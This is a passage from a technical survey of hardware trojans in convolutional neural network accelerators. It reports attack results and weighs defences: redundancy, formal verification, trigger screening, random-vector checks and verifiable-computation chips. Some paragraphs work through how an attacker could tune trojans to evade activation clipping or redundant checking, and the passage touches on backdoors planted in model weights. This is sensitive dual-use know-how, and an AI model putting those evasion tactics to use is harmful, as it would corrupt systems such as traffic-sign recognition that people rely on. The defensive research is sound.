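In *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, Sun, Halak and Kazmierski (2025) tested trojans in networks that already used ReLU6. They designed accelerators for three small image networks, MobileNet V2, ShuffleNet V2 and GhostNet, and put a trojan in one kind of layer at a time. The networks classified greyscale images of German traffic signs, either all 43 types or just ten, most of which were speed limits.

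Their attacker works at the stage of system integration or manufacture and can alter only one processing element. The trigger is hidden in the values that the accelerator reads from a certain memory address. The payload depends on the layer:

- In convolutional, normalisation and fully connected layers, it switches an approximate multiplier to a less precise mode.
- In a ReLU6 unit, it makes the output leave the range 0 to 6.
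- In a max-pooling unit, which should pass on the largest of several activations, it passes on the smallest.

The unit that picks the final answer has the same circuit as a max-pooling unit, so the same change would make it choose the class with the lowest score.

Each layer has four "important" processing elements, which handle the centre of the image, and usually twelve others for the edges. The table gives the share of images misclassified. Ranges cover the different sets of signs and, for MobileNet V2, two network sizes.

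| Processing element with the trojan | MobileNet V2 | ShuffleNet V2 | GhostNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4–6% | 5–9% | 5–9% |
| Convolution | 6–8% | 8–14% | 4–11% |
| Normalisation | 6–8% | 7–10% | 5–11% |
| Fully connected | 5–8% | 6–9% | 5–9% |
| Max pooling, centre | 16–35% | 24–31% | 25–33% |
| Max pooling, edges | 9–12% | 11–12% | 8–10% |
| ReLU6, centre | 73–78% | 88–89% | 88–91% |
| ReLU6, edges | 71–73% | 68–72% | 68–70% |
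| Final classification | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The networks classified 91% to 96% of images correctly without a trojan and 9% to 32% with a trojan in a ReLU6 unit. Most answers were wrong even when the altered unit handled only the edges of the image. An accelerator reuses each unit for many activations, so one altered circuit can corrupt a large part of a layer.

The clipping circuit is therefore also a target. A trojan there can both produce a harmful value and remove the limit that should have stopped it. A later clip might still reduce the error, but in these networks the later ReLU6 layers did not prevent most of the damage.

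The results are a less reliable guide to which layers are most vulnerable in general, because the payloads differed in strength. The convolutional trojans in the table made a multiplier slightly less precise, which is a much milder change than pushing activations out of their normal range. A trojan that made a multiplier produce very large numbers might have done much more harm. The researchers ran most of the tests in a software model of the accelerators, after checking that it matched simulations of the circuits, and did not manufacture a chip. They used the results to decide which units to protect with redundant copies.

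### Trojans that clipping does not reach

The same experiment gives direct evidence of two ways to get around an upper limit on activations. The max-pooling trojan always passes on a value that the network computed, so a limit based on normal activations would not clip it. This trojan still caused the accelerator to misclassify up to 35% of images. The trojan in the final classification unit acts after every ReLU6 in the network, and it caused the accelerator to misclassify every image.

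Ranger's main tests excluded the network's last layer because limiting its values had not prevented wrong answers. This weakness matters little for random faults, since that layer accounts for only 0.0047% of the values in VGG16 that a fault could hit, but a trojan's designer can choose to put the payload there.

HAMLOCK does this, but Amgain and colleagues did not include activation clipping among the defences they tested against it, and none of the clipping studies described here tested HAMLOCK. The way its circuits work still suggests how the two would interact.

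HAMLOCK's simplest version fires when the sign bit shows that an edited neuron's value is positive. Clipping a value from 20 to 6 would not hide this signal, because the sign stays the same. The trojan also probably reads the value before ReLU, and therefore before the clip, because ReLU turns negative sums into zero and the sign bit can then no longer distinguish them from positive ones.

Clipping has a better chance against the versions that look for a large exponent, if the trojan reads the activation after the clip. For example, a ceiling of 6 would stop a trojan that fires at 8 or more. But an attacker who knew the ceiling could make the trojan fire at 4, as long as ordinary images kept the neuron below that. The zeroing rule would also erase a triggered activation of 20, but the attacker could scale the neuron's weights so that the trigger produced 5. Either change might make the trojan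 fire by accident more often, because it leaves less room between ordinary and triggered values. The attacker could avoid the clip altogether by connecting the trojan to a wire before it.

The payload changes the final logits, which ordinary activation clipping does not limit. A designer could limit the logits too. In the earlier example, the trojan raises the "cat" logit from 2.1 to 16.8, while "dog" has 3.4. Clipping logits to 10 would still leave "cat" ahead. Setting any logit above 10 to zero would put "dog" back in the lead, but the attacker could avoid this by adding 1 to the exponent instead of 3. That would double the "cat" logit to 4.2, which is within the limit and still higher than 3.4.

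## Testing the chip and checking its results

A trojan that swaps the "cat" and "dog" logits gets past every defence described so far. The weights are authentic, the chip holds the right key, and the swapped logits, such as 2.1 and 3.4, are both ordinary scores. The only sign is a wrong answer that looks like an ordinary mistake. Engineers can look for such a trojan before they use the chip, or check the chip's results while it runs.

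### Testing and measuring the chip

A functional test runs inputs through a circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Lee and colleagues explain that it works well when a trojan's trigger fires often and its payload has an obvious effect.

In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues put five trojans into the design of a small accelerator for MNIST digits. The trigger was rare: a particular sequence of inputs, followed by a wait of a set number of clock cycles. Random images never set it off in seven days of simulation. They then activated each trojan deliberately and ran 5,000 images.

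| Effect of the trojan | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No trojan | 99.64% |
| Replaces one of the nine pixels entering the convolution circuit | 96.96% |
| Replaces five of the nine | 45.42% |
| Replaces all nine | 11.4% |
| Replaces the weights | 6.32% |
| Leaks the weights | 99.64% |

An accuracy test would miss the last trojan even if it happened to trigger it.

An attacker can also use the test data to design a trigger. Lee and colleagues describe some triggers that activate on values about three standard deviations from the average, which the attacker estimates from the validation images supplied for testing the chip. The owner can counter this by supplying images with a different distribution from the real ones. This takes little effort, but Lee and colleagues say it is not foolproof.

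Power and timing measurements can detect a trojan before it is triggered, because its extra gates can draw current even while it is inactive. But complex circuits are hard to model accurately, which makes it difficult to predict how much current a clean chip should draw. Many methods therefore compare the chip with a "golden" one known to be free of trojans, but no such chip exists if the foundry has put the trojan in every chip.

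The trojan also has to stand out from the normal differences between chips. The trojans in the table added an average of 0.4% to the circuit's area and 0.33% to its power use, and caused no delay. HAMLOCK added at most 0.10% to the area. Lee and colleagues cite one method that needs no golden chip and uses machine learning to look for anomalies in magnetic field images from a quantum diamond microscope.

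The owner can also take some chips apart layer by layer and compare images of them with the layout. This destroys the chips, so the owner can check only a sample, not the chips in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests saving time by scanning only certain components, such as a security module. It also points out that when the designer is untrusted, checking that the chip matches the design is not enough, because the design itself may contain a backdoor.

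### Verifying the design

Formal verification covers all possible behaviours of a design instead of a sample. An engineer writes a property that should always hold, and a program either proves it or finds a counterexample. A rare trigger doesn't have to occur by chance, because the program checks the triggered state along with all the others.

Chen and colleagues wrote properties specifying which routes data may take. Data should reach the convolution circuit only from the on-chip memory, and weights should reach the chip's outputs only through the convolution circuit. The program found all five trojans, taking 0.3 seconds on average.

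However, the researchers designed the trojans themselves, so they knew which routes to check. The network was also small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Checking routes would not reveal an extra gate that flips a bit along a permitted route. To find such a gate, engineers also need properties that define the correct result of each operation. Chen and colleagues wrote these properties by hand for every module.

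*TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning instead of handwritten properties. It turns the design code into a graph and trains a neural network to recognise trojans in it. On the researchers' own dataset, the method found 92.30% of the trojans, and 98.66% of its alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms would probably be lower in practice, because trojans are much rarer in real designs than in a dataset built to contain them.

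Both methods examine only the design files, so neither can find a trojan that a foundry adds afterwards.

### Repeating the calculation on spare units

A chip can check itself while it runs by doing the same calculation on more than one processing element. Sun and colleagues designed two such countermeasures for the accelerators they had attacked. Both protect only the types of unit where the trojans did the most damage: ReLU6, max pooling and final classification.

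In selective hardware redundancy, the chip has three copies of each protected unit. All three receive the same inputs, and a voting circuit passes on the value that most of them produce. If a trojan makes one copy of a max-pooling unit output 1 while the other two output 5, the next layer receives 5.

The other countermeasure combines hardware and time redundancy. For each type of unit, it adds two checking units and a spare. In each clock cycle, a control circuit picks one working unit, gives its input to the two checking units and compares the three outputs. If the checking units agree on a different output, the spare replaces the working unit. The control circuit then moves on to the next unit.

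The table compares the two when an attacker who knows the design puts a trojan in the most damaging place still available. Without a trojan, the networks misclassified 4% to 9% of images.

| Protection | Extra area | Recovery time | Images misclassified under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No recovery | 100% |
| Selective hardware redundancy | 6–10% | Immediate | 9–14% |
| Hardware and time redundancy | 0.2–0.4% | Up to 52–148 clock cycles, depending on the network | 5–14% |

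Sun and colleagues report that protecting every processing element by majority vote increases area by 99%, which is surprisingly low for three copies of everything. Selective protection adds much less area because the protected units are much smaller than those that contain multipliers.

The multipliers are still unprotected. The mild trojans that Sun and colleagues put there did little harm, but neither countermeasure would detect a stronger one.

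Checking the units in turn also leaves gaps. The ShuffleNet V2 design has 144 ReLU6 units and checks one per cycle. A trojan that altered a single output would have about a one in 144 chance of doing so while that unit was being checked. An attacker who knew the order could avoid that risk.

Both countermeasures assume that the attacker alters a single unit. Sun and colleagues argue that changing many units would disturb the chip's power and timing enough for tests to detect. They suggest adding more copies to withstand a stronger attacker. But if a vendor or a design tool puts the trojan in the processing element's original design, every copy contains it and produces the same wrong value. The copies would also agree if their inputs were already wrong. For example, Warnecke and colleagues' trojan replaces weights on their way into the buffer, so every copy would receive the same false weights.

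Using chips from different makers avoids some of these shared faults. An owner could have two foundries make the same chip and compare the outputs, but *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) points out that this gives no assurance if the foundries collude. The paper counted only 13 top-end foundries, in five countries. *SANNA*, by Poptani, Mittal and colleagues, combines fast third-party processor cores with trustworthy "home-grown" cores that check the results. If the home-grown cores are much slower, they need a way to check a result without repeating all the work.

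### Disrupting and screening triggers

Some defences target the trigger instead of the wrong result. *Tamper resistant design of convolutional neural network hardware accelerator* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mechanism that shuffles an image's pixels and blocks and replaces pixel values according to a random mapping. A trojan triggered by a certain pattern in a certain place is then unlikely to receive that pattern.

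This mechanism prevents trojans from activating but does not detect them. Yu and colleagues report that it suppresses most existing hardware trojans and makes backdoor attacks through poisoned training data much harder. Lee and colleagues note that it doesn't stop a trigger that responds only to a certain value, wherever that value occurs. It should also have no effect on a trojan triggered by a counter, such as the one in *FINN-Tro*.

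Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues (2020), in *CLEANN*, screen each image for signs of a trigger. CLEANN first learns what normal data looks like from a small set of clean images, which don't need labels. It builds a dictionary D of typical patterns by minimising

‖X − DV‖² + γ‖V‖₀

X contains the clean data, and V specifies how much of each pattern to use. γ sets how strongly the second term penalises the number of patterns used. CLEANN then rebuilds each new image from a few of these patterns. Ordinary parts of an image are easy to rebuild, but a trigger usually leaves a large error.

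CLEANN checks each image for triggers twice. Before the image enters the network, CLEANN checks small patches for unusual frequencies and blanks out suspicious regions. It later checks the features in the network's second-to-last layer, which can reveal a trigger that looks natural in the image, such as a sticky note.

In five tests on digits, traffic signs and faces, CLEANN reduced the attack success rate from 58.6–100% to 0–1.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2 percentage points. CLEANN also recovered the right answer for 98.7% of digits containing a trigger, but for only 41.4% of faces with a large watermark across them. It screened 11 images a second on a small embedded processor and 28 on a server GPU. CLEANN also has a faster version built for an FPGA.

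All five attacks were backdoors in the model's weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about hardware trojans. If CLEANN blanked out a sticker before the trojan could read it, the trojan would not fire. A trojan triggered by a counter has no input pattern for CLEANN to find. HAMLOCK might also get past the second check, because its edited neurons barely affect the model's normal calculation and its payload acts after the second-to-last layer.

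### Checking a matrix multiplication with a random vector

A trusted chip can check an untrusted accelerator's arithmetic with far less work than redoing it. Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) notes that fully connected layers, convolutions and batch normalisation can all be written as matrix multiplications.

Suppose A contains the activations for several inputs, B contains the weights, and the accelerator returns C as their product. The trusted chip picks a random vector r and tests whether

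A(Br) = Cr

Because of the brackets, the chip first multiplies B by r, which gives a vector, and then multiplies A by that vector, so it never has to multiply two matrices. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method of computing AB takes a billion multiplications, while the test takes three million.

For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), the correct product AB has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12).

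| Rows of the returned C | r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6), (10, 12) | (1, 2) | (16, 34) | (16, 34) | Correct C accepted |
| (4, 6), (10, 13) | (1, 2) | (16, 34) | (16, 36) | Wrong C rejected |
| (4, 6), (10, 13) | (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Wrong C accepted |
| (4, 6), (12, 11) | (1, 2) | (16, 34) | (16, 34) | Wrong C accepted |

In the third case, the zero in r hides the error in the second column. Choosing r from a very large set makes this unlikely. Let D = C − AB be the error. The test accepts C only if Dr = 0. If an entry of D is not zero, only one value of the matching entry in r can make that row of Dr zero, whatever the other entries of r are. When the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p and each entry of r is picked at random from p values, the chance of accepting a wrong C is at most 1/p. For a prime close to 2<sup>61</sup>, that is about one in 2.3 quintillion.

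In the last case, the attacker knew r and chose two errors that cancel out. The trusted chip must therefore keep r secret until the accelerator has committed to an answer. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a check that does this by freezing the claimed C before drawing the random vector.

The test, known as Freivalds' algorithm, saves little when the accelerator multiplies a matrix by a single vector, as *Maverick* (2026) points out. This is what happens when a network processes one input at a time. But a model's weights are fixed, so the trusted chip can do most of the work in advance. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) uses this approach. For a weight matrix W, the chip picks a secret random vector s and computes v = sW once. When the accelerator later claims that Wx = y, the chip only has to test whether

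v·x = s·y

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 8,192 multiplications instead of nearly 17 million.

Floating-point results are harder to check because rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on a clean chip. The test therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a small malicious error could fit within it. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the overhead of the random-vector test on three kinds of chip. The overhead shrank as the matrices grew, but faster chips needed larger matrices before the test became worthwhile. The faster chips' arithmetic units are built for large square matrices and handle the test's long, thin ones less efficiently.

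The test also has to use the right matrices. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) lists three conditions: the input must match the previous layer's output, the multiplication must be correct, and the weights must match the hash of the intended model. A trusted chip that applied the test with its own copy of the weights should catch Warnecke and colleagues' trojan, because the accelerator would have multiplied by different weights.

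The random-vector test does not cover ReLU, max pooling or the final choice of class, because they are not matrix multiplications. In *Slalom* (2018), a trusted execution environment hands only the linear layers to a faster processor on the same machine, checks the results and does everything else itself. This division would suit the accelerators that Sun and colleagues studied, where the worst trojans were in the units that the test does not cover.

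### Chips that prove their results

An interactive proof can check a whole computation. The untrusted chip, called the prover, returns its answer, and a trusted verifier sends it random challenges. Each round turns a claim about one layer's values into a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the input remains. The verifier has the input, so it can check that claim directly.

In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) used this method to check neural networks running on an untrusted cloud server. They tested networks with three and four layers. The method applies only to networks that can be written as additions and multiplications, but their network for MNIST digit recognition still reached 99.4% accuracy.

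Wahby and colleagues designed a pair of chips called Zebra specifically to counter hardware trojans. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the fast prover, and a trusted foundry with older technology makes the slow verifier. With d layers of G operations each and an output y, a wrong answer passes with a probability below

(⌈log₂|y|⌉ + 5d log₂G) / p

For 20 layers of 16,384 operations, an output of the same width and a prime near 2<sup>61</sup>, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong result is about one in 1.6 quadrillion. The guarantee holds however the prover has been altered, so the check doesn't depend on predicting the kind of trojan.

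Zebra beats running the whole computation on a trusted older chip only if the prover's technology is more than a decade ahead and the computation has tens of thousands of operations. On large number-theoretic transforms, a calculation used in signal processing, it was two to three times better than the older chip. Even when Zebra only matches the older chip, it uses orders of magnitude more resources than running the computation on the fast chip without a proof. For a transform of 1,024 points, the verifier's computation used an estimated 2,700 microjoules and the prover's only 10. These figures come from simulations and models, not manufactured chips.

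Zebra also needs data that a trusted party computes in advance and that its operator must regularly receive on a hard drive. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) describes a later design, Giraffe, which counts this preparation in its costs. For large batches, Giraffe's prover does about ten times the work of the plain computation. Giraffe breaks even on operating costs when it runs about 30 copies of the same computation in parallel on different inputs. A neural network that processes many images at once has this structure, but the absolute cost is still very high.

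Neither system was designed for neural networks, and a computation written only as additions and multiplications becomes much larger when it includes comparisons, such as those in ReLU. Lee and colleagues describe SafeTPU, an accelerator by Collantes, Ghodsi and Garg that deals with this. It uses a proof specialised for matrix multiplication and activation functions. It saves work by exploiting zeros in the network and reusing the accelerator's convolution circuits, but still adds overhead to the original chip.

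### Leaks, refusals and bad models

A proof of correct results does not reveal a trojan that leaks data. The weight-stealing trojan that Chen and colleagues built left every answer unchanged, so a chip containing it could pass every check of its results. Redundant processing elements have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues therefore favour combining functional tests with power and other physical measurements to look for such trojans. Wahby and colleagues require the prover to connect only to the verifier, perhaps with separate power supplies and shielding. The proof itself needs this isolation, which would also leave a trojan fewer ways to send data out.

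The chip can also give no answer, or keep giving answers that fail the check. The verifier can block wrong results but cannot supply correct ones. Wahby and colleagues suggest a fail-safe such as a kill switch, but a moving car would also need another way to recognise road signs.

A proof shows only that the chip ran the intended model correctly. It would expose HAMLOCK's hardware when the trojan raised a logit, because the result would no longer match the model's weights. It would not expose a backdoor that is entirely in the weights, because running that model correctly produces the wrong answer.
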